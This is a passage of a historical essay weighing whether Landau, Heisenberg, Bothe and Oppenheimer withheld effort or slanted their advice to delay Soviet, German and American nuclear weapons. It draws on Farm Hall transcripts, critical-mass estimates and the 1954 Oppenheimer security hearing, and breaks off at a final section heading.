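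Like Landau, Sakharov at first preferred pure physics. Gorelik (1999), in *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov*, writes that Sakharov twice declined invitations from senior officials to join the atomic project. Holloway says others also managed to stay out, though giving their reasons in public would have been dangerous. In 1948 Sakharov joined Tamm's group studying the hydrogen bomb and came up with the design, the kind of contribution Landau avoided. He explained in his memoirs that the Soviet Union needed a deterrent against the United States and that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power, and he never renounced this reasoning, even after he became the country's best-known dissident. During his weapons work he went well beyond deterrence, and Hargittai notes that he proposed using hydrogen bombs to destroy densely populated foreign ports.

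In Holloway's account, moral doubts came later. After Hiroshima, the Soviet physicists felt that the main responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built the bomb first and used it. Sakharov's doubts began with the test of November 1955, when he saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out. He campaigned for limits on testing but did not slow his work on weapons, including the largest bomb ever exploded. Kurchatov and other leading scientists had already warned the government in March 1954 that a war fought with 50 to 100 hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth, but they too kept delivering weapons. Landau shared his opinions only with friends and left the project when he could.

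### Whether Landau delayed anything

No one has shown that Landau delayed either the Soviet atomic bomb or the hydrogen bomb. The timing of the atomic bomb depended on the supply of plutonium, so faster calculations would probably not have brought the 1949 test forward. Landau's group helped make the calculations for the "layer cake" hydrogen bomb reliable, and the bomb worked in its August 1953 test, with a yield of about 400 kilotons.

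If Landau delayed the project, it could only have been through ideas he never offered. The layer cake could not be scaled up without limit, and the project did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, which Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich devised, until November 1955. Landau might have found that design earlier if he had looked for it, but there is no sign that he was close to it or that he steered away from it. Sakharov and Zeldovich were looking, and on Holloway's reading they needed an American test in the spring of 1954 to set them on the right track.

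Holloway describes one clear delay to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949, the leading physicists met at the weapons laboratory, concluded that such a bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria, preoccupied with the coming atomic test, did not act on the recommendation until Truman announced the American program about six months later. He immediately asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950.

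## Withheld or slanted advice in Heisenberg's case

Werner Heisenberg hinted after the war that he had helped keep a bomb from Hitler, and others have since made that claim for him much more boldly. Landau could hold back only his own effort and ideas, but Heisenberg was one of the physicists who advised German officials on whether a bomb was worth paying for.

Advice about a new weapon usually contains facts about how it would work, an estimate of the time and cost, and a recommendation. An adviser who wants to stop the weapon can slant any of these. Leaving out a fact is risky, because another expert may supply it. A pessimistic estimate is safer, because nobody can check it until the work is done. The safest approach is to give the facts and the estimate honestly but recommend nothing. The officials then have everything they asked for, and the program may still end because nobody argued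 for it.

The claim that Heisenberg stopped the German bomb in one of these ways relies on four premises: he knew Germany could build a bomb in time to matter, he did not want it to, he shaped his advice or research to prevent it, and the state's decision depended on what he said.

The writer Thomas Powers accepts all four in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). He argues that Heisenberg kept information from the authorities and exaggerated the difficulty of a bomb. Time's review quoted his conclusion about the project: "He killed it." The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), was sure that Heisenberg would have built a bomb if he could, and thought he had failed because he misunderstood how one works. Walker finds no conspiracy and thinks that officials and scientists judged that a bomb could not be built in time for the war. The physicist Klaus Gottstein,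 who worked at Heisenberg's institute from 1950 to 1970, believes that this judgment was sincere and spared Heisenberg a choice he was glad to avoid.

| | Expected a bomb in time | Unwilling to build it | Slanted his advice | Determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rose | No, he thought it needed tons of uranium-235 | No | No | Yes, through his error |
| Walker | No | Possibly | No | No, Army Ordnance did |
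| Gottstein | No | Never had to decide | No | In part, since officials accepted his assessment |

### What Heisenberg himself claimed

Heisenberg's article of November 1946 gives two explanations for why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. In the second-to-last paragraph, he wrote that until 1942 the Germans expected the war to end soon and had no interest in a weapon they could not use quickly. After that, he wrote, the war was going too badly for them to finish one. Walker calls this an excellent summary. But in the last paragraph, Heisenberg added that the physicists had tried from the beginning to keep control of the project and had used their influence as experts to steer it away from weapons.

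In the English version of his account, which *Nature* published in 1947, Heisenberg explained that the experts had not asked for a great industrial effort because winning support would have meant promising early results, which they knew they could not deliver. Landsman (2002), in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, considers this a fair account. It describes advisers who declined to oversell a project, as honest advisers should, whatever they think of the government.

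Heisenberg said more about morality in private. In April 1948 he wrote to the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, a friend from Leipzig, that he had realized near the end of 1941 that nuclear weapons were probably possible, and that the thought of any ruler having them had shocked him. He added that he would have considered it a crime to make them for Hitler. As Landsman points out, however, Heisenberg never says in his 1969 memoir that he would have refused to build a bomb if it had been possible. In other writings he said he was glad events had spared him the decision.

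In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956, the journalist Robert Jungk turned these hints into a story of German physicists who conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Accounts differ over who was to blame for the exaggeration. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), Jungk later admitted that Heisenberg and his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had taken him in, and called his book an example of wishful thinking. Gottstein says Jungk embellished what they had told him. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he would not like to be misunderstood as having resisted Hitler, but Jungk printed only the complimentary part of the letter in the Danish edition.

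The physicist Rudolf Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's, wrote in his New York Review of Books review of Powers's book that he knew of no evidence that Heisenberg had ever publicly claimed to have refrained for moral reasons. That is slightly generous, given the ending of the 1946 article. But Heisenberg's public claim was vague and concerned the physicists as a group, and it was Powers who specifically claimed that Heisenberg alone stopped the bomb.

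### Whether he expected a bomb in time for the war

Heisenberg knew early on that a bomb was possible in principle. In December 1939 he told Army Ordnance in his first report that only nearly pure uranium-235 could explode, and that it would be far more powerful than any existing explosive. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) finds that the report also contains what he needed to work out a critical size. He considered a uranium sphere of radius R with a neutron source, and compared the number of neutrons that escape with the number the source supplies. The ratio is 1/cos(R/l), where l is the diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons spread through the material. As R approaches πl/2, the cosine approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit, which means that the chain reaction sustains itself at that radius.

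Heisenberg was thinking about reactors and never put in the values for uranium-235. He could not have done so accurately, because the Germans had not measured how readily fast neutrons split it. But he had some idea of how much a bomb would need. The army's review of February 1942, which urged an industrial effort, gave a figure of 10 to 100 kilograms. Walker thinks this estimate came from Heisenberg, as do Meyer and Schwarz. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, recalled Heisenberg telling him that a few kilograms would do. In June 1942 Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg is supposed to have answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. That story comes only from postwar recollections, including his own.

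On 6 August 1945, Heisenberg gave a very different figure for how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. The Allies were holding him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. When the six o'clock news reported an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Heisenberg did not believe it, and doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn asked why he used to say that 50 kilograms was enough and now said two tons. Heisenberg answered that he would rather not commit himself.

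Later that evening, after a second broadcast had convinced him, Heisenberg explained the calculation to Hahn. Each fission in pure uranium-235 releases about two neutrons, and each of these can cause another fission. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split nearly half a kilogram of uranium. A neutron travels about 6 centimeters between collisions. Because it changes direction at random, its distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 54 centimeters after 80 steps. Heisenberg took this as the radius of the bomb and said it would weigh about a ton, but a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 13 tons.

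Peierls explains that the mistake was to assume that the sphere must be large enough for a neutron to make all 80 collisions inside it. Many neutrons can escape without stopping the reaction, so the sphere only has to be large enough that each neutron, on average, produces one more before it gets out. On 14 August, after a week's thought, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with the correct argument and a critical radius of 6.2 centimeters, which gives a mass of about 19 kilograms.

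Rose believed that Heisenberg made the faulty calculation in 1940, relied on it throughout the war, and therefore never recommended an all-out effort. The figure of 10 to 100 kilograms is hard to fit into this account. Rose replied that it referred to plutonium, and Landsman thinks he was probably right. But a plutonium bomb needs about a third as much material as a uranium-235 bomb, so a physicist who understood either one should not have expected a hundredfold difference. Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms is also a problem for Rose, because it concerned uranium-235 and Hahn brought it up unprompted. Physics World's *Still uncertain about Heisenberg* (1999) concluded from Heisenberg's talks of 1942 and 1943 that he understood more than Rose allowed, and criticized Rose for tending to ignore or reinterpret evidence against his thesis.

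Rose also had some evidence that the Germans confused a bomb with a reactor. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, his reply to a review by Walker, cited reports by a member of Heisenberg's team on a "reactor-bomb", an enriched-uranium reactor that would run out of control. This shows confusion in the group, but British physicists had considered similar designs, and Heisenberg had already written that an explosion required almost pure uranium-235.

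Meyer and Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg deliberately gave too high a figure at dinner on 6 August because he suspected that the British were listening and hoped to trade German knowledge to the Allies. A month earlier, however, he had laughed at the idea of microphones and called the British a bit old-fashioned in such matters. He also repeated the large figure to Hahn once he knew that the Americans had a bomb, when there was much less to protect. To explain the repetition, Meyer and Schwarz suggest instead that he was simplifying for a chemist. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had never worked out the number carefully and had forgotten his earlier estimate.

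Peierls's view is similar, and he had personal experience of Heisenberg's carelessness with numbers. As a student in the late 1920s, he had to check whether Heisenberg's uncertainty principle could explain a recent observation. A simple estimate would have shown that the effect was at least a hundred times too large. Someone this careless could easily have given different figures for the critical mass on different occasions without properly deriving any of them. Powers thinks the quick recovery shows that Heisenberg had known the answer all along, partly because the lecture included a reflector, a layer that sends escaping neutrons back into the bomb. Peierls answers that reactors use reflectors too, and Heisenberg had worked on reactors for years.

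Even if Heisenberg had been certain that a bomb needed only kilograms of fissile material, he might still have thought one out of reach. The Germans did not know how to separate that much uranium-235, and making plutonium required a working reactor, which they did not have. In October 1941 Heisenberg wrote to a friend that it was "imagination run wild" to consider using atomic energy for large-scale destruction, though he did not rule it out for the distant future. He had reason to be careful in a wartime letter, but his disbelief at Farm Hall also suggests that he thought a bomb out of reach. He was among the last in the house to accept that one existed, which would be hard to explain if he had spent the war hiding from officials how quickly a country could build one.

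Powers argues that Germany could have tested a bomb in 1943 because its work began in 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project. Peierls replies that both sides needed laboratory studies first, and that the Germans began theirs at most six months before the Allies. The Germans also lacked cyclotrons, the machines producing beams of particles that the Allies used to measure how nuclei behave. Powers cites a report that Heisenberg told Milch in 1942 that the Americans might have a bomb around the end of 1944. If the report is true, Heisenberg thought a wartime bomb possible, at least for the Americans. But the source is his own recollection in a postwar magazine interview, and his behavior in August 1945 contradicts it. The first premise therefore fails, because Heisenberg thought a bomb possible but not during the war.

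### Whether he wanted Germany to have it

Heisenberg may still have disliked the idea of a German bomb, even though he did not expect one. The Farm Hall transcripts are the best evidence of what he and his colleagues felt, but they have serious gaps. British staff transcribed only what seemed important to them and then reused the recording discs, so readers cannot hear the speakers' tone. For all but a few passages, only the English translation survives, so readers cannot check it against the original German.

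The scientists also disagreed about why they had failed. Weizsäcker said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn did not believe him. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, said the claim might be true of Weizsäcker but was absurd as a description of everyone. Karl Wirtz, another physicist, thought things would have gone well if they had started properly in 1939. Heisenberg said they had been "not 100% anxious to do it" and that the state trusted them so little that even willing scientists would have had trouble getting the project approved.

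A scientist who is not fully eager to work on a weapon may still cooperate. Two days after hearing about Hiroshima, the interned German scientists agreed on a memorandum saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. The physicist Max von Laue, who was interned with them but had not worked on the project, later called this agreed explanation the *Lesart*, or version. The scientists already knew how the world would judge them when they wrote it, but they gave a practical explanation even though a moral one would have been more flattering.

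Some of Heisenberg's wartime behavior counts against the idea that he tried to keep a weapon from his government. Physicists he visited in occupied countries remembered that until 1943 he expected Germany to win and thought this the best outcome available. Niels Bohr remembered their much disputed talk in September 1941 similarly. In 1947 Heisenberg wrote to Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos Mission, that the scientists had known how terrible a Nazi victory would be for Europe but could not look forward to Germany's utter defeat either. Walker finds this letter hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's conduct during the war. It may well describe some of what he felt, since a patriot who feared both outcomes had reason to want a strong Germany and to be uneasy about Hitler having the bomb.

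Heisenberg was never ordered to build a bomb, so any reluctance he felt was never tested. Rose was certain that he would have built one, while Peierls calls the question anybody's guess. Van der Waerden and Goudsmit agreed in 1948 that nobody should condemn a man for what he might have done in other circumstances. By the same reasoning, nobody should give him credit for it either. Heisenberg's letter to van der Waerden is some evidence that he was reluctant, but nothing from the war years shows that he had decided against a bomb.

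### Whether he slanted his advice or his research

One message from the war says that Heisenberg was holding back. Fritz Reiche, a physicist who escaped from Germany to the United States in spring 1941, carried it for another physicist, Fritz Houtermans. In Peierls's paraphrase, Houtermans reported that many German physicists were working on an atomic bomb but that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. The message deserves attention because in 1941 neither Heisenberg nor his friends needed an excuse for failure.

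Peierls does not trust the message, because Houtermans did not belong to the project and may not have known what was happening in it. Peierls adds that the first part of the message was misleading, since nobody was building a bomb, and that this makes the second part hard to accept. His first objection is stronger. A refugee carrying a message from memory could fairly describe the army's uranium research as work on a bomb, and Walker himself calls it a weapons program. But the message is at best secondhand, and Peierls's paraphrase mentions nothing Heisenberg did to cause a delay. It may show only that Heisenberg had expressed some reluctance and that Houtermans had heard about it.

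The advice Heisenberg and his colleagues gave officials is much better documented, and it was hardly discouraging. In 1940 Weizsäcker pointed out in a secret paper that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could serve as an explosive. Landsman notes that this idea had only military value at the time, since nobody yet knew how to use plutonium for civilian power. A group that wanted to keep bombs off the agenda could have said nothing. In February 1942 Heisenberg explained to top research officials how to obtain material for a bomb, in a talk that appears in Heisenberg and Cassidy (1995), *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. He told military audiences about the plutonium route at least twice that year.

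Heisenberg later told the writer David Irving that the scientists had kept the possibility of producing plutonium in reactors to themselves, and his wife repeated this in her book about him. This is the only precise claim of withheld advice in the case, and the documents from 1942 refute it. In his 1946 draft, Heisenberg had written openly that a reactor could produce explosive material. After he showed the draft to colleagues, the printed version said only that Weizsäcker's work made this more probable and that nobody had discussed how to do it in practice.

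If Heisenberg slanted his advice at all, he may have slanted it in favor of the project. Van der Waerden asked him in 1948 whether he had praised the project's military potential only to get money for physics. Heisenberg said in a later interview that he had joined it to obtain research funds. He also used it to keep young physicists away from the front, where Paul Müller, a member of his team, was killed after the army called him up. For both purposes he needed officials to stay interested, but not so interested that they would demand a bomb by a certain date, because he and some of the other scientists feared being sent to a concentration camp if they failed. An adviser with these worries would mention bombs, ask for modest sums and promise nothing soon. An adviser who secretly opposed the bomb might do the same, but he probably would not have mentioned plutonium.

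At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had "the moral courage" to recommend, in the spring of 1942, that the government employ 120,000 men on the project. Anyone who reads this as a confession of restraint has to explain the word "courage", which suggests that he saw asking for the men as the braver course. *Time* more plausibly connects the remark with the serious consequences of failure. He does not seem to be saying that he kept silent to prevent a bomb.

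The evidence of withheld effort is a little stronger. Bagge complained in his diary on 7 August 1945 that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235. He removed the complaint when he published the diary in 1957. By then, he and Diebner were arguing that the Germans had never seriously considered a bomb. Heisenberg had indeed played no part in isotope separation, but he was a theorist with little aptitude for experiments. Paul Harteck, who was much better suited to the work, was in charge of it in Hamburg.

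Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought that Heisenberg might have avoided calculating the critical mass because he did not want to know it. But nobody at the time was asking Heisenberg for a bomb design, and he is not known to have told anyone during the war that he was avoiding the calculation. Lack of interest explains the missing calculation just as well.

Heisenberg probably slowed the reactor work, though not on purpose. He preferred to arrange uranium in layers, and Walker thinks his insistence on finishing these experiments late in the war may have held back progress. Diebner and others wanted to move on to a better design, a lattice of uranium pieces suspended in heavy water. Heisenberg also took much of the available uranium for his own experiments, sometimes at the expense of Diebner and Harteck. He held back his rivals because he badly wanted to be first to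 achieve a chain reaction, although the effect resembled a deliberate attempt to obstruct the most promising work. Landsman describes his wartime effort to complete a reactor as almost irrational.

There is good evidence that Heisenberg did not push for a bomb, but almost none that he shaped his advice to prevent one. Walker goes further and calls such steering implausible, because the physicists knew a bomb could not be built before the war ended and so had no reason to prevent it. This is slightly too strong, since Heisenberg could have taken precautions against something he thought unlikely, or in case the war lasted longer than he expected. But those precautions would have included keeping quiet about plutonium, which he did not do.

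### Bothe's graphite measurement

The German project contained one error that looks like sabotage, made by Walther Bothe, a leading experimental physicist in Heidelberg. The reactor needed a moderator, and graphite is cheap and plentiful. Bothe tested graphite from Siemens and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor to work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single Norwegian plant. Enrico Fermi used graphite for the first successful reactor, in Chicago in December 1942.

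The graphite contained traces of boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly. Bothe missed these impurities because they escaped into the air when he burned his graphite to ash, so he wrongly blamed the carbon for the absorption. In the United States, Fermi and Leo Szilard guessed that impurities were the problem and insisted on purer graphite.

Few reports would have served a physicist who wanted to ruin the reactor program better than Bothe's. The figures would have looked honest, and if anyone had found the error, he could have called it a mistake. The measurement itself would not show whether the error was deliberate, so sabotage and an honest mistake would be observationally equivalent. An error like Bothe's is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, even if it would have helped a saboteur.

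The error also did less damage than is often thought. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle repeated the work, found the impurities and told Army Ordnance. Walker found that the army took Hanle's result fully into account but still chose heavy water, because very pure graphite would have cost too much in large quantities. Heisenberg had also calculated that a graphite reactor would need much more uranium. Germany had occupied Norway, so the army could order the Norwegian plant to raise its production from 20 liters to a ton a year. In hindsight, relying on heavy water was a bad choice, because the Allies repeatedly attacked the plant, but the army made that choice after Hanle had caught the error.

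Heisenberg nevertheless blamed Bothe, writing in the 1946 draft that the mistaken measurement had held up the entire project. Bothe protested and Heisenberg softened the passage, but the story spread anyway and made Bothe a scapegoat. Heisenberg's complaint does not fit well with the claim at the end of the same article. He could have regretted the delay to the reactor while welcoming the lack of a bomb. But he had told officials that a reactor could make bomb material, so a group steering Germany away from nuclear weapons should have found Bothe's mistake convenient.

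### Whether the decision turned on him

Heisenberg said the decisive meeting took place in June 1942, when he and a few other scientists met Albert Speer, the minister of armaments. He told Speer that Germany could not build a bomb fast enough to affect the war. Speer then offered support for a small reactor. If this meeting settled whether Germany would try to build a bomb, Heisenberg's advice may have been decisive.

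Army Ordnance had already decided to keep the research at laboratory scale when Heisenberg met Speer. Walker dates the decision to more than half a year before the meeting. According to Bagge and Diebner, who knew the project from inside, the army gave up control of it because the physicists said they could not meet the army's December 1941 demand for something of military use within nine months. Bagge and Diebner's history does not mention Heisenberg's meeting with Speer. The army's long review is from February 1942, later than Walker's date for the decision, but Army Ordnance may have made up its mind before the review was finished. Either date is before the meeting, so Speer could not have been the one who turned down the bomb.

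The army also did not depend on Heisenberg for advice. Diebner, whom The New York Review of Books describes as an expert on chemical explosives and a member of the Nazi Party, had his own group and experiments. Harteck had proposed nuclear explosives to the army in the first place. The review of February 1942 recommended the industrial effort that Heisenberg says he lacked the courage to recommend, and it included the encouraging figure of 10 to 100 kilograms. Army Ordnance received this enthusiastic advice and rejected it because Germany was short of materials and had more urgent uses for them. More discouraging advice from Heisenberg could have changed little. The nine-month deadline would have ruled out a bomb in any country, regardless of who answered for the physicists.

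Rose's explanation has the same difficulty, because he also makes the outcome depend on Heisenberg, but on his mistake rather than his scruples. Landsman thinks the mistake played some part but that Rose greatly overestimates its importance. In 2016 the German physicist Manfred Popp again argued from the Farm Hall transcripts that the Germans did not know how to build a bomb. He may be right, but the army's reasons for refusing would also have applied to a correct design. The low priority and limited resources that Reed names did not depend on what Heisenberg understood or wanted.

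The meeting with Speer was still an opportunity to reopen the question. Irving, who later became notorious as a Holocaust denier, wrote in his 1967 history of the project that the physicists' greatest failing was that they did not fire Speer's imagination. An eager Heisenberg, with his Nobel Prize, might have obtained more money than Diebner's group could. But his pineapple remark, if he made it, was a strange way to discourage a field marshal who wanted to destroy London. More money would also not have been enough, because Germany would have needed separation plants or large reactors, workers to build them and years to run them. It would have had to hide all this from Allied bombers, which it ultimately could not keep away even from its heavy water supply.

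## Lack of enthusiasm as a charge against Oppenheimer

Officials accused J. Robert Oppenheimer of slowing the American hydrogen bomb, first by opposing it and then by failing to support it. He fought the charge, though Heisenberg's admirers gave Heisenberg credit for similarly holding back a weapon. The officials had far better evidence than historians have about the German program, including forty witnesses under oath, the papers of the committee Oppenheimer had chaired and eleven years of surveillance.

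### What the committee advised in 1949

The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, a few weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked whether it should start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members attended, and none endorsed the effort. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon, and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on whether the Soviet Union would renounce the weapon too. They thought instruments could probably detect a test that broke such a pledge.

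The majority of the General Advisory Committee objected mainly that the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, would kill vast numbers of civilians and might become a means of genocide. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to damage 20 to 100 times as much ground. The radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area increases with the energy to the power of two-thirds, and a thousandfold increase in energy damages about 100 times the area. A thousand separate fission bombs would release the same energy as the single large one and could damage ten times as much ground. The committee could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper or more expensive than fission bombs for the damage it did. The majority also argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

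In the same report, the members asked for more nuclear weapons of other kinds. They wanted the Commission to study new plants for bomb material, step up work on battlefield atomic weapons, and build a neutron source, partly to make tritium, a heavy, radioactive form of hydrogen. They hoped to use the tritium in "boosters", fission bombs with some fusion fuel added. These requests are hard to reconcile with a wish to weaken the American arsenal. John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, later testified that Oppenheimer had been more militant than some of his colleagues and willing to consider even preventive war.

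The committee's technical advice does not look slanted either. It gave the project a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and an adviser who wanted to kill the project with a pessimistic estimate would have given worse odds. The majority sounded gloomier in their separate statement, where they wrote that nobody could be certain the weapon was possible at all. But the Commission received that statement together with the estimate and could compare them.

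Oppenheimer's treatment of the ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, is more troubling. Seaborg was in Sweden during the meeting. He had written to Oppenheimer on 14 October that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not". Oppenheimer left this out of his report. At the hearing he testified that he had not known Seaborg's opinion, and he did not admit receiving the letter until the government's lawyer confronted him with it. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) cited the episode as one of six examples of his bad character.

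Leaving out a colleague's opinion is one way to slant advice. Smyth (1954), a physicist and one of the five commissioners, wrote in his dissent, *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, that he found it hard to believe Oppenheimer had forgotten Seaborg's letter, and even harder to see what he could have gained by suppressing it and then turning it over to the Commission in his files. Seaborg had warned that his thoughts were tentative, and he raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December. The omission counts against Oppenheimer's candor, but it probably made no difference to the advice, because one hesitant letter would not have outweighed the views of eight members who had heard the whole discussion.

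### How the advice became an accusation

The commissioners passed on the committee's advice with a memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, saying that they could not finally resolve the question. On 31 January 1950, Truman resolved it by telling them to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, an essay on the hearing, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman a few months later because he wondered whether someone who had disapproved of the program should lead a committee working on it. He stayed on. Up to this point, the government knew about both his objections and his offer to resign.

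The accusation took shape in Congress, where William Borden, the executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, arranged for a history of the hydrogen bomb program that would identify what had delayed it and who was responsible. The history ran to nearly 100 single-spaced pages and named Oppenheimer as a primary cause, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case. The history's compilers assumed there had been delays, although this most needed proof.

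In November 1953 Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of his facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. President Dwight Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in early December, and on 23 December Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent him a letter of charges.

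Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had slowed the hydrogen bomb program by continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, declining to cooperate fully and persuading other scientists not to work on it. He added older allegations about Oppenheimer's friendships with Communists. The majority of the security board that heard the case in 1954 made milder findings about the bomb. They found that Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon, that other scientists knew this, and that he did not encourage anyone to join the work after Truman's decision. They concluded that, as a result, the program attracted fewer good people and a concerted effort started later.

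The government's charge that Oppenheimer lacked enthusiasm resembles a charge of withheld effort, except that an unenthusiastic adviser may contribute all his own work and ideas and withhold only his influence over others. This makes the charge unusually hard to answer. Oppenheimer could point to reports he had written and meetings he had chaired, but he could not show enthusiasm he had not felt, and nobody had told him how much his job required.

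### Opposition, silence and recruitment

Oppenheimer's opposition in 1949 is beyond dispute, but in 1954 he played it down, telling the board that he had opposed only a crash program. When Roger Robb, the government's lawyer, read him the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, he conceded that it "opposed the program" as a whole, in an exchange printed in Time's *National Affairs*. Oppenheimer, facing a board that might punish him for reluctance, shaded his account in the direction that helped him, as Heisenberg had when he emphasized his own reluctance for readers who would admire it.

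Two Berkeley witnesses supported the claim that Oppenheimer's opposition spread. Luis Alvarez, a physicist, testified that after the Soviet test he and Ernest Lawrence found nearly all the scientists they approached eager to begin work on the hydrogen bomb. He expected Oppenheimer to be eager too, but Oppenheimer told him that if the United States built the bomb, the Russians would follow. Wendell Latimer, a chemist, remembered meeting practically no opposition in the first two or three weeks, and then a change. Oppenheimer may have turned people against the weapon, but their account would also fit if scientists simply liked the project less once they had thought about it. Latimer said he had been trying to build up pressure for the bomb, so he may have mistaken early politeness for support. Fermi and Rabi hardly needed Oppenheimer to persuade them, since they called the weapon "an evil thing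 considered in any light", stronger language than he signed.

After the hearing, the remaining complaint about Oppenheimer's conduct after January 1950 was that he had kept silent. Truman had directed the committee not to discuss its reasons or procedures, and Hans Bethe testified that Oppenheimer obeyed very strictly. Bethe publicly criticized the hydrogen bomb program in early 1950. When he consulted Oppenheimer about a statement he was making with others, Oppenheimer gave no opinion, as far as Bethe could remember. Someone secretly working against the program might have been expected to help him.

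Truman's order stopped Oppenheimer from explaining why he had opposed the weapon. His critics could fairly reply that it need not have stopped him from telling colleagues he now accepted the decision. He could have made a few telephone calls on the program's behalf, but apparently did not. Still, other physicists were refusing to join for their own moral and strategic reasons, and Oppenheimer could not have removed those by announcing that he had accepted an order.

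Bethe's own recruitment is one test of the claim. He started work on thermonuclear reactions in the summer of 1950. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had mainly hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, because conclusive proof would have given the United States the greatest security. The program thus gained one of the world's best nuclear theorists, although he disliked the weapon and Oppenheimer had not urged him to join.

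This hope gave Bethe no reason to do poor work. A false proof that the bomb was impossible would have been worse than useless for his purpose, since Soviet physicists could have found the mistake and built the bomb. He needed the right answer, which was also what the program needed. When the bomb turned out to be feasible in 1951, he concluded that the United States should have it first and as soon as possible.

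Bethe's claim, like Heisenberg's statements, is retrospective, but he made it in much less favorable circumstances. He was under oath at a hearing about whether Oppenheimer had been too unenthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, and he volunteered that he had joined the work hoping it would fail. If he had been inventing a motive, he would probably have chosen a more convenient one.

### Whether the program lost any time

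Bethe testified that there had been no delay, because until 1951 nobody had a design worth pursuing. In the design scientists favored in 1949, a fission bomb would start fusion in part of the fuel, and the reaction would then spread down a long tube. After Truman's order, physicists at Los Alamos made new calculations, and the design looked less promising the longer they worked on it. Bethe said more people would not have helped, because they would have had nothing useful to do.

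In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller, a physicist who had long wanted to build the weapon, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed another approach. Radiation from the fission bomb would compress a capsule of fusion fuel to a very high density before the fuel was ignited. Bethe called the idea a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, and he credited it to Teller. Oppenheimer told the board that he could not explain why nobody had thought of it sooner. The first successful test followed in November 1952.

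The old design also appeared to need a great deal of tritium, which reactors could make only by making less plutonium. An atom of plutonium weighs about 80 times as much as an atom of tritium, so each gram of tritium meant about 80 fewer grams of plutonium. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Commission from 1950 to 1953, testified that building one hydrogen bomb might have meant giving up between 20 and 80 plutonium bombs. A censor removed these figures from the published transcript. The figures give some support to the argument that a rush in 1949 would have weakened the United States for several years.

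Bethe was a friend of Oppenheimer's and had opposed the program himself, so he had reasons to deny that opposition had done any harm. His praise of Teller, who testified for the other side, makes him more believable. But part of his argument is open to question, because the calculations that exposed the weakness of the old design came after Truman's order. If more people had done them earlier, they might have abandoned the design sooner and had more time to look for a better one. That would not have guaranteed the insight they needed, but it would have made it more likely.

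This objection is weak when applied to Oppenheimer's advice in 1949. The committee reported on 30 October and Truman decided on 31 January, so the advice delayed the decision by at most three months. A longer delay could have arisen between 1945 and 1949. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, the board found that Oppenheimer knew the effort in those years was "relatively meager" and unlikely to succeed for many years at that pace. But his superiors were responsible for that pace, and the country had no policy of building the weapon quickly for him to obstruct.

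For the period after the order, the government would have needed to identify people who stayed away because of Oppenheimer's silence and show that their work would have produced the 1951 idea sooner. General testimony about low morale could not establish this. The board also noted that he had questioned the feasibility of the existing program until the late spring of 1951. Given what Bethe said about the calculations, Oppenheimer's doubts were sound, and he stopped voicing them around the time the new idea made them obsolete.

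In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller was asked whether he meant to suggest that Oppenheimer was disloyal. He said he did not, and that it would be presumptuous of him to analyze Oppenheimer's motives. He also said that he found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated and would feel "personally more secure" with public matters in other hands. This testimony was damaging, but it was a judgment about whether to trust Oppenheimer, not evidence that he had deliberately held back the bomb.

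### The findings in 1954 and the order of 2022

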